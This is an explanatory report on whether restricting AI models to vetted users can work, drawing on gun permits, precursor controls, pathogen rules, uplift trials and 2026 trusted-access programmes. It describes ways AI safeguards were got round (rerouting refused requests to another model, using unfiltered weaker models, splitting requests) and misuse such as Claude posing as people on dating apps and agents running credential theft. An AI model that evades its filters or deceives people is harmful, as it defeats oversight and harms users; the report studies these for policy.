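US federal law requires licensed gun dealers to run background checks on customers, but private sellers usually don't have to. A permit-to-purchase law closes that gap by requiring the buyer to get a permit first, often in person from the police or a sheriff. Connecticut adopted one for handguns in 1995, requiring at least eight hours of safety training and a minimum age of 21. Missouri, which had required permits since 1921, repealed its law in 2007. The two states provide a rough test of the effects of adopting and repealing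 such a law.

Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated the effect of Connecticut's 1995 handgun permit law by comparing the state with a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average gun homicide rate before 1995 closely followed Connecticut's. Over the next ten years, Connecticut had 40 per cent fewer gun homicides than this comparison predicted. Homicides by other means did not fall in the same way, which makes a general decline in violence a less likely explanation.

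The weakness of the estimate is that the mixture of states used for comparison was mostly Rhode Island. If something unusual raised the number of murders in that very small state, Connecticut's law would look more effective than it was. McCourt and colleagues (2020) extended the data to 2017 and estimated a smaller reduction in gun homicides, of 28 per cent. They also estimated a 33 per cent reduction in gun suicides.

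In Missouri, by contrast, Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) found that the gun homicide rate rose by 23 per cent after the repeal, with no matching change in other homicides. Police also began to recover more guns that Missouri shops had recently sold. This is a sign of diversion, since a gun found at a crime scene within months of its sale has often come from somebody who bought it for another person. But Missouri loosened its self-defence law in the same year, and although the study tried to allow for other laws, the effects of two changes that begin together are hard to separate.

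RAND (2026), an American research organisation, has graded studies like these for ten years. It rates the evidence for an effect as limited, moderate or supportive, but The Trace (2024) reports that most combinations of a law and an outcome get no better than "inconclusive". RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence that permit laws reduce adult suicides. The final edition of RAND's review, published in January 2026 and covering 207 studies, expresses increased confidence that the laws may reduce homicides. Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026) reports that the evidence for that effect is still graded "limited".

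Other reviewers are less cautious. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls the evidence that licensing reduces gun homicides and suicides "strong". The disagreement is partly about how much researchers can learn from a few states. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that researchers have only 50 states to compare and are often counting rare events. Few states have adopted or repealed a permit law in the period with good data, and more papers on Connecticut would not be independent tests. Rosanna Smart, who helps run the RAND project, warned in The Trace that weak evidence doesn't mean a law is ineffective. Permit laws probably save lives, but the estimate of 40 per cent is too uncertain to base plans on.

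RAND gives some of its stronger grades to rules that do not vet buyers. Napoletano reports supportive evidence that safe-storage laws reduce deaths among children, and moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. Storage laws apply to people who have already passed every check, and waiting periods delay all buyers, dangerous or not. RAND also found moderate evidence for banning gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders, and stronger evidence where the law made them hand over guns they already had.

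### The ingredients of methamphetamine

In the 1990s, producers made most methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are ordinary ingredients of cold and asthma medicines. A federal law that took effect in 1994 required distributors of these precursors (chemicals used to make other chemicals) to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and ended an exemption for ephedrine tablets.

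In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationally. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the aftermath using the DEA's records of drug purchases and hospital, treatment and arrest data, much of it from California.

The price of methamphetamine immediately tripled, and its purity dropped from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people arrested for any crime fell by 55 per cent. There was no sign of a substantial drop in violent or property crime.

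The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment and arrests returned close to their old levels within eighteen months, as producers found other suppliers. Dobkin and Nicosia had no unaffected country to compare with, but the changes were so sudden and large that coincidence is a poor explanation. It is more doubtful that anybody could repeat the success. The DEA was lucky that so much of the supply came from two companies, and the suppliers that replaced them had good reason to be harder to find.

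Later rules aimed at customers instead. Several states, and then Congress in 2006, moved pseudoephedrine behind the counter. Buyers had to show identification and sign a logbook, much as arsenic buyers had done in 1851, and could buy only a limited amount. Methamphetamine makers responded by paying groups of people, all of whom could pass the check, to go from shop to shop and buy the maximum at each one.

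Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) found that state restrictions on pseudoephedrine sales cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent but had no detectable effect on how much of the drug people used. Small home laboratories closed, and large producers in Mexico supplied the market instead. When Mexico also restricted pseudoephedrine, the producers switched to a method that didn't need it. The drug sold in the United States in recent years has been cheap and more than 90 per cent pure.

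The rules still prevented accidents, even if they left drug use unchanged. They closed a third of home laboratories, which burn down houses and poison the children who live there. They also inconvenienced people with colds, who had to queue at the pharmacy counter.

### Dangerous pathogens and the trusted insider

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from an American supplier. The supplier became suspicious when he telephoned to ask about the delay. Buying the bacteria was not itself illegal, so he was convicted of fraud for misrepresenting himself in the order. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents.

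The system became much stricter after 2001. A laboratory that keeps a select agent must now register, accept inspections, keep an inventory and report any loss. Everyone with access needs an approval that is based on an FBI check and renewed every three years. The law excludes several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and people committed to a mental institution by a court. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to monitor it afterwards.

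Most of these rules were a response to letters containing anthrax spores that were sent to journalists and two US senators in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the letters, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI then turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades and had helped the FBI examine the letters. He died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In 2010 the Department of Justice closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

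No court tested that conclusion. The scientific part of the case depended on a combination of a few unusual genetic variants in the mailed spores, which the FBI traced to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the work at the FBI's request. It found that the results were consistent with a link to the flask but did not prove one, and that nobody could identify the source of the spores from the scientific evidence alone. The government also relied on evidence that the council did not assess, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory before the letters were posted. Some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty.

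The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person that a test of competence is meant to let in. Even if it had the wrong man, an insider remains a likely source, because investigators traced the strain in the letters to fewer than twenty laboratories. More than a hundred people had access to material from the flask that the FBI identified as the anthrax's source.

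A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later read Ivins's medical records and concluded that his history should have kept him out of the laboratory. The Army could have found this information if it had looked. The panel was judging in hindsight, however, and already knew what the FBI believed. Many scientists see a psychiatrist at some point, and some would stop going if it threatened their jobs. Ivins kept his access until late 2007, several years after the stricter checks came in.

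Expertise makes some accidents less likely, but it doesn't reliably prevent them. In 2015 the US Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax by mistake for more than ten years. Staff had used radiation to kill the spores, but their tests had failed to detect the ones that survived. Nearly 200 laboratories received material from these batches, directly or indirectly, though nobody fell ill.

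Expertise therefore makes a user safer mainly when the danger is an accident of a kind the profession already understands. An expert who intends harm is more capable of causing it. In the simple model of vetting described earlier, a competence test would tend to select the applicants for whom access adds most to the chance of a successful misuse. The test may still be worth having, since there are few experts and most dangerous people are not experts. But, as the Shipman case also suggests, it needs to be combined with checks on applicants' records and supervision of how they use their access. The same problem arises with unauthorised use of AI models that developers have limited to vetted users.

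Nobody can say how many attacks the select agent rules have prevented, because there were too few before 2001 for a decline to be visible. The harm to research is easier to measure. Dias and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola and found that, after the new laws, each million dollars of funding produced between a half and a fifth as many as before. Some of that drop may have come from a sudden increase in funding rather than from the rules.

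### Features of the more successful restrictions

The pesticide bans have the best record of these measures. The 1995 action against precursor suppliers worked very well for a few months, and handgun permits probably work to some extent. The table lists the features that seem to have helped and compares them with those of a digital file that anyone can copy, such as an AI model's weights.

| Feature | Where it helped | A file that anyone can copy |
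|---|---|---|
| A few suppliers to control | Two companies sold more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine | Everyone with a copy can supply others |
| Stocks that run out | South Korean pesticide suicides fell over about three years as old stocks ran down | Using the file does not use it up |
| Delay at a dangerous moment | Waiting periods for guns | The only delay is before the first download |
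| A way to take it back | Orders to surrender guns in domestic violence cases | Nobody can check that a person has deleted every copy |
| A safer product for honest users | Sri Lankan farmers switched pesticides without losing crops | Possible, if a safer file does the same job |

A copyable file lacks the first four features once it is public. The last can survive, but it protects people only if those who have the more dangerous version give it up, and they have little reason to when a file takes no effort to keep. A pesticide ban can succeed even if some farmers hide a few bottles, because they will eventually use them up.

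Pathogens are the physical hazard most like digital files, because a scientist can grow a new stock from a trace of the old one without changing the inventory. This is why the select agent rules focus so heavily on the people in the laboratory. But growing and keeping a pathogen takes equipment and training, which copying a file does not require beyond the ability to use a computer.

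## How much harm can unskilled people do with AI help?

Growing a pathogen takes training, and an AI model might replace some of it. How much it can replace largely determines whether access to AI should depend on the user, because the more expertise it replaces, the more people could use it to do harm. If AI helps only existing experts, keeping it from the public prevents little harm, because most people couldn't do much damage with it anyway.

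Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, one in 100,000 wants to cause mass deaths and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it with a pathogen. That makes 500 people with the motive and 5,000 with the skill. If the two are unrelated, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that anybody has both. An AI model that made everyone an expert would give all 500 the skill. If a much weaker model raised their chance of success from zero to one in a hundred each, and all 500 tried, the country could still expect five successful attacks.

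Lack of skill has probably stopped some attacks. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, says that many past attempts to make biological weapons failed largely because the people involved lacked the right expertise.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who can use an AI model with similar people who can't. Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups at random and give everyone the same task. The control group can normally use the internet, because the aim is to measure what AI adds to the tools people already have. Researchers then have to block that group's access to both chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines.

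Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks as proxies. In some trials, volunteers write a plan, which experts grade. In others, they answer exam questions or do laboratory work with harmless materials.

These substitutes can exaggerate the danger by leaving out difficult steps, such as getting equipment without anyone noticing. A written plan can also impress graders and still fail in the laboratory. But trials can also understate the danger. A volunteer paid by the hour has less reason to persist than a determined attacker, who might spend years trying and get help from friends. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the largest laboratory trial, points out that trials measure the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. If the participants use the model badly, the trial will miss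 what a more practised person could get from it.

### Early trials of written plans

In January 2024 RAND published an exercise in which small teams played attackers planning a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use one of two AI models. Experts graded 15 plans and found no statistically significant difference between those written with and without AI.

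A team's make-up seemed to matter more. Two teams with no background in biology or using AI came last and third from last, although both had a model. With so few teams, the exercise could have missed a moderate effect, and the models often refused to help.

OpenAI published a larger trial of GPT-4 in the same month, with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. With access to the model, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither increase was statistically significant.

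### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory, because a good written plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience.

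In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. Staff gave them safety training but did not teach them any procedures or tell them which materials to use.

The researchers randomly chose 77 people to have access to the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers also blocked email and messaging. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

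The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so, which was very different from what experts had expected.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

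The trial had too few successes to measure AI's effect precisely. The confidence interval ranges from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of the control group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes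 that the models probably did not have a large effect, and that only a bigger trial could measure the effect precisely.

Five people in the control group completed the core tasks within eight weeks, with almost no experience and no AI. Lack of training is therefore a serious obstacle but not an absolute one, at least in a laboratory that someone else has equipped and stocked. An attacker would also have to set up the laboratory and join the separate tasks into one working process, which the trial didn't require.

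### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and most did a single task. The models were again from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

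Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates.

One of the tests covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with AI, while expert virologists scored 22 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

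The models often did better alone than novices did with AI help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. About half of the participants were unsure what to believe when they compared answers from different models, and some evidently rejected good advice.

AI made no clear difference to scores on one task. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because both groups had received the scientific paper containing the key method, so the control group did not have to find it. If they are right, AI helps with such tasks partly by finding the right source, and it helps a novice less if they already have that source.

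Unlike the laboratory trial, this one left the models' ordinary safeguards on. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This is a poor result, but the questions came from tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a request for help with an actual attack might have been easier to recognise.

### Why the two trials disagree

One explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgement that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale says that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells "and hoping". Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

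Novices also ask worse questions. Experts who write test questions include the relevant details and use the correct terms, but a beginner whose cells are dying may not realize it or know which details to mention. A photograph might have helped, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded one.

The models' mistakes were another large part of the problem. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing the work by hand.

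The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces, though many had also asked for wrong ones. Only 12 of the group finished the task, so the count made it look as if most had failed at the handwork. However, the notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41 per cent.

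If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did choose correctly, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. These figures also leave out the control group, so they don't measure how much uplift better advice would have produced. They do show that many of the failures came from a computer error, which a better model can avoid. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

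*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience to stop attackers, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The control group's five successes partly support this argument. The AI group's disappointing performance is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but little reassurance about those of late 2026.

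Only a new laboratory trial could measure the difference. METR proposes running one about every six months and says money is not the main difficulty. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology questions cost, but it took four people more than a year to organise. Developers released four new leading models during the trial. METR notes late results are useful only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards, which assumes the developer has kept control of the model.

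### Developers' tests of newer models

Developers can test a model before release, and they publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own 2025 trials of its model Claude Opus 4. The result was one reason the company released the model with stricter safeguards, although trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

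More recent tests have focused more on people who already have some expertise. In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, who wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to the model averaged 64 per cent of the available marks, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet. Even the best plan would not have fully worked.

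Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers later, stronger models. The company treated Mythos 5 as capable of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model did not reach its threshold for helping people make new ones, but found this much harder to decide than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic thought the less capable Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up experts' work.

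These are a company's judgements about its own products, and they don't measure how often novices succeed in a laboratory. But they suggest that experts may get dangerous help from AI before beginners can turn its advice into a working weapon. In that case, denying the public access would leave much of the danger.

### Cyberattacks

A novice doesn't have to understand the steps of a computer attack if an AI model can carry them out. The model can run commands itself, check immediately whether they worked, and try again with almost no effort if they didn't.

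The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

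A person had to give the model its goal and a connection to the network, but did not have to plan the attack or carry it out. But the simulation was easier to attack than many real targets, because no staff were trying to stop the intruder and setting off alarms carried no penalty. So the result shows that a model can do most of an expert's work against a weakly defended network, but not that a beginner could use one to break into a well-defended bank.

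Criminals have also used AI to make up for missing skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By the following year, AI was running large parts of some attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals stole login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. People still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen.

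According to Anthropic, a politically motivated hacker and several criminals each attacked multiple victims in ways that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they coordinate the AI, rather than in technical skill. A person can learn to do this without knowing how to break into a network, and free software already does some of the coordinating.

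This evidence is limited because Anthropic sees only its own users and chose the most notable cases for its report. Some of the attackers were skilled, including a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Even so, the case that AI can replace expertise is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, because AI did the work itself in some of these operations.

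For some crimes, AI mainly replaces labour. Anthropic found a company running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as people looking for a partner. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Few people could keep up thousands of conversations at once, though most could write a flirtatious message.

Physical weapons still pose problems that software can't solve. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket. The group tested the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. The group already had the hardware and some experience using it, which a lone beginner would lack.

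### Anthropic's disclosure about biological research

The September 2026 report also described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request to help write a grant application. The proposed research would have made a naturally occurring virus more harmful, and although the application presented the researchers as civilians, the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The service's developers had built a way to redirect requests to another company's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the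 operator returned within days.

Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how a bird virus adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked this work, so the researcher used two weaker models that didn't have them. Anthropic estimated that these models provided mostly clerical help, such as organising data, and some help with study design. In a third case, a customer of another unauthorised service had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and the filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

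In the other two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the company had blocked "bad actors". That description fits many of the cyberattacks better than the five biology cases. Anthropic described the people in those cases as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. Its filters also stopped only some of the work, and it banned several accounts for using Claude from an unsupported country. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

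The disclosure is therefore evidence that scientists doing sensitive research want American AI models enough to evade the rules. It doesn't show that anyone made a weapon, or what an unskilled person could do, since all five cases involved people with scientific training.

It also reveals a weakness in safeguards designed to stop novices. Anthropic had built its biological filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, so the filter did little to hinder the research on toxins. The company concluded that filtering technical questions is not a reliable way to determine an expert's intent, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has checked.

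## How do AI developers limit a model to vetted users, and does it work?

Developers began limiting access to language models in 2019, when most people expected nothing worse from them than convincing fake text. Even then, developers faced the main choice in vetting, which is whether to let approved users download the model or give them hosted access.

### GPT-2, structured access and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs. The company published a small version but held back the full one because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or messages impersonating someone. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was a staged release, in which the developer widens access as it learns more about the risks.

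In August, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two young computer scientists trained and published their own version, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, so its history is poor evidence on whether delaying a release can prevent serious harm.

OpenAI hosted its next model, GPT-3, and made customers apply to use it through an API. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued more generally that developers could let people use a model without giving them a copy. Developers had tended to consider only publishing a model or keeping it secret. Shevlane wanted them to limit what people could do with the model, and also to stop people from altering it or working out how to copy it. Users who could alter the model could remove the limits by training it further.

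Meta vetted people who asked for access to LLaMA, but it let approved users download the weights instead of hosting the model itself. After the weights leaked, Meta sent takedown notices to some of the sites involved, but by then nobody knew how many copies existed.

Vetting is fragile when users download the model, because a single careless or dishonest recipient can leak it. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. If the same people used a hosted model, a careless one would expose only an account, which the developer could close.

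### Sorting requests by who is asking

The text of a request often can't show whether it comes from a thief or from someone testing a network with the owner's permission. A thief can also claim to have permission.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls such requests "grey-zone". One example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need to know this, but the answer could also interest someone who wanted a virus to escape the immune system. A developer that judges requests by their text alone will refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. An attacker can also split an obviously harmful request into questions that each look ordinary.

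Wybitul proposes that developers check facts about the user that are hard to fake. Before anyone asks a question, the developer and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof users need for each. In his biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, but users must pass an identity check to get laboratory protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR and have a biosafety certificate to get details of viral surface proteins.

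1. **Credential.** The user proves an identity or qualification, and the developer records it on the account. Wybitul puts the cost of an ordinary identity check at under $2.
2. **Risk category.** As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
3. **Decision.** The system compares the category with the user's credentials. If the user lacks the right one, it refuses and explains which proof is missing. If it is unsure of the category, it may let the model answer but keep fuller records and review the answer before sending it.

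The second step is the hardest technically. The developer could train a separate model for each kind of user. This would be robust because the public model would not contain the restricted knowledge, but it might require dozens of models. The developer could instead use a filter that screens the model's answers, as several developers already do. The filter has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it checks and can miss things. Wybitul suggests storing each sensitive subject in a separate part of one model, which would run only for authorised users. Anyone who tricked the system into leaving that part off would not get the knowledge stored in it. The design was untested when he proposed it.

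Wybitul argues that the scheme can help legitimate users without reducing safety, if the developer asks for proof only when it would otherwise have refused. A user who doesn't want to be checked is no worse off than before. But an attacker who would also have been refused can now try a forged or borrowed credential, so safety depends on the quality of the checks. A certificate is also much better evidence of who somebody is than of why they are asking, and insider threats in pathogen research have come from people with strong credentials.

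Blocking the dangerous requests that models currently answer would burden users more, because they would need verification to get answers they can now get without it. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of requests. The figure is low because most people never ask an AI model about pathogens. Biologists would bear nearly all of the inconvenience, so the share of all requests affected is a poor guide to how much the checks would slow research.

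### Four tiers for biological tools

Many specialised AI tools for biology come from university laboratories, which lack a large company's staff for checking users. Carter and Butchello (2026) offer these developers a simpler scheme in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The scheme sorts whole tools, rather than individual answers, into four risk levels and sets easier conditions for hosted access than for downloads.

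| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | A general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
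| 4. High | A model of dangerous pathogens' genomes, validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A user might need a working institutional email address and a link to a relevant organisation to count as identifiable and legitimate. A user who needs to show a reason would also go through a stronger identity check, such as a video call, and show signs of being part of the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or ask a colleague to confirm the plans. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often ask for more when an order resembles part of a dangerous pathogen, including a signature from the customer's biosafety officer.

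Hosting lowers the requirements by one level, because the host can watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests and keep its filters in place. Google DeepMind also sets looser requirements for hosted use of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

The scheme is weakest where it lets approved users download the most dangerous tools. Carter and Butchello would use a licence to forbid those users from sharing them, but Meta's conditions did not stop the LLaMA leak. Carter and Butchello also suggest letting users work with the weights inside a protected computer system that blocks downloads. Requiring this for level 4 tools would be safer than leaving it optional.

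Small laboratories may also struggle to keep checking users when staff leave or a grant ends. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend shared platforms that would check users for many tools at once. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to make the decisions, because automated checks can fail to recognize legitimate users with unusual careers.

### The programmes of 2026

Large developers now run trusted access programmes mainly for cybersecurity, where the most capable models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has had two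 tiers since August. In April, OpenAI also launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, for approved organisations.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing the same month, giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners used it to search their own software for flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Google followed in September with the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners at its launch (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

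The companies set their own conditions, apart from government orders on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. The table compares these conditions, with those for GPT-Rosalind given as of its launch.

| Programme | Who can qualify | Checks | What approval unlocks | Monitoring and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations doing defensive security work | Identity, intended use and risk | Fewer refusals from some general models | OpenAI monitors use; users may test only systems they have permission to test |
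| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations doing advanced security testing | As for Blue, with a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Models trained for security research | Extra monitoring of cyber tasks; for GPT-6 Cyber, requests from approved networks by default |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | US organisations doing biological research | Purpose, safety oversight and security | A specialised biology model | The organisation limits use to approved staff |
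| Anthropic's Project Glasswing and verification programmes | Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research | The organisation and its purpose | Claude Mythos, without some of the public model's safeguards | Anthropic looks for misuse and can close accounts |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Governments, operators of essential services and technology companies | Security history and record of ethical conduct | Early or exclusive access to Gemini models for security work | The organisation tracks its employees' use and may not share or sell access |

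A contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. According to OpenAI, even after approval, the ordinary safeguards stay in place until an administrator turns on the new access for particular employees or projects. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* limits access to each partner's internal teams for security, incident response or testing.

These programmes have changed quickly. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a small group of Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which has a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, the top level of OpenAI's own risk scale. OpenAI said all Daybreak Red customers would get access within weeks (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Less than a month later, it announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, with early access for eligible customers (ETV Bharat, *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం*, 2026).

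Anthropic has moved from a separate restricted model to two versions of the same one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If a request sets off Fable's filters, a weaker Claude model answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), business customers outside the verification scheme can use Mythos 5.2 only through a product that scans their code for flaws. In December Anthropic also made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted security teams in the US public sector through a government version of Amazon's cloud.

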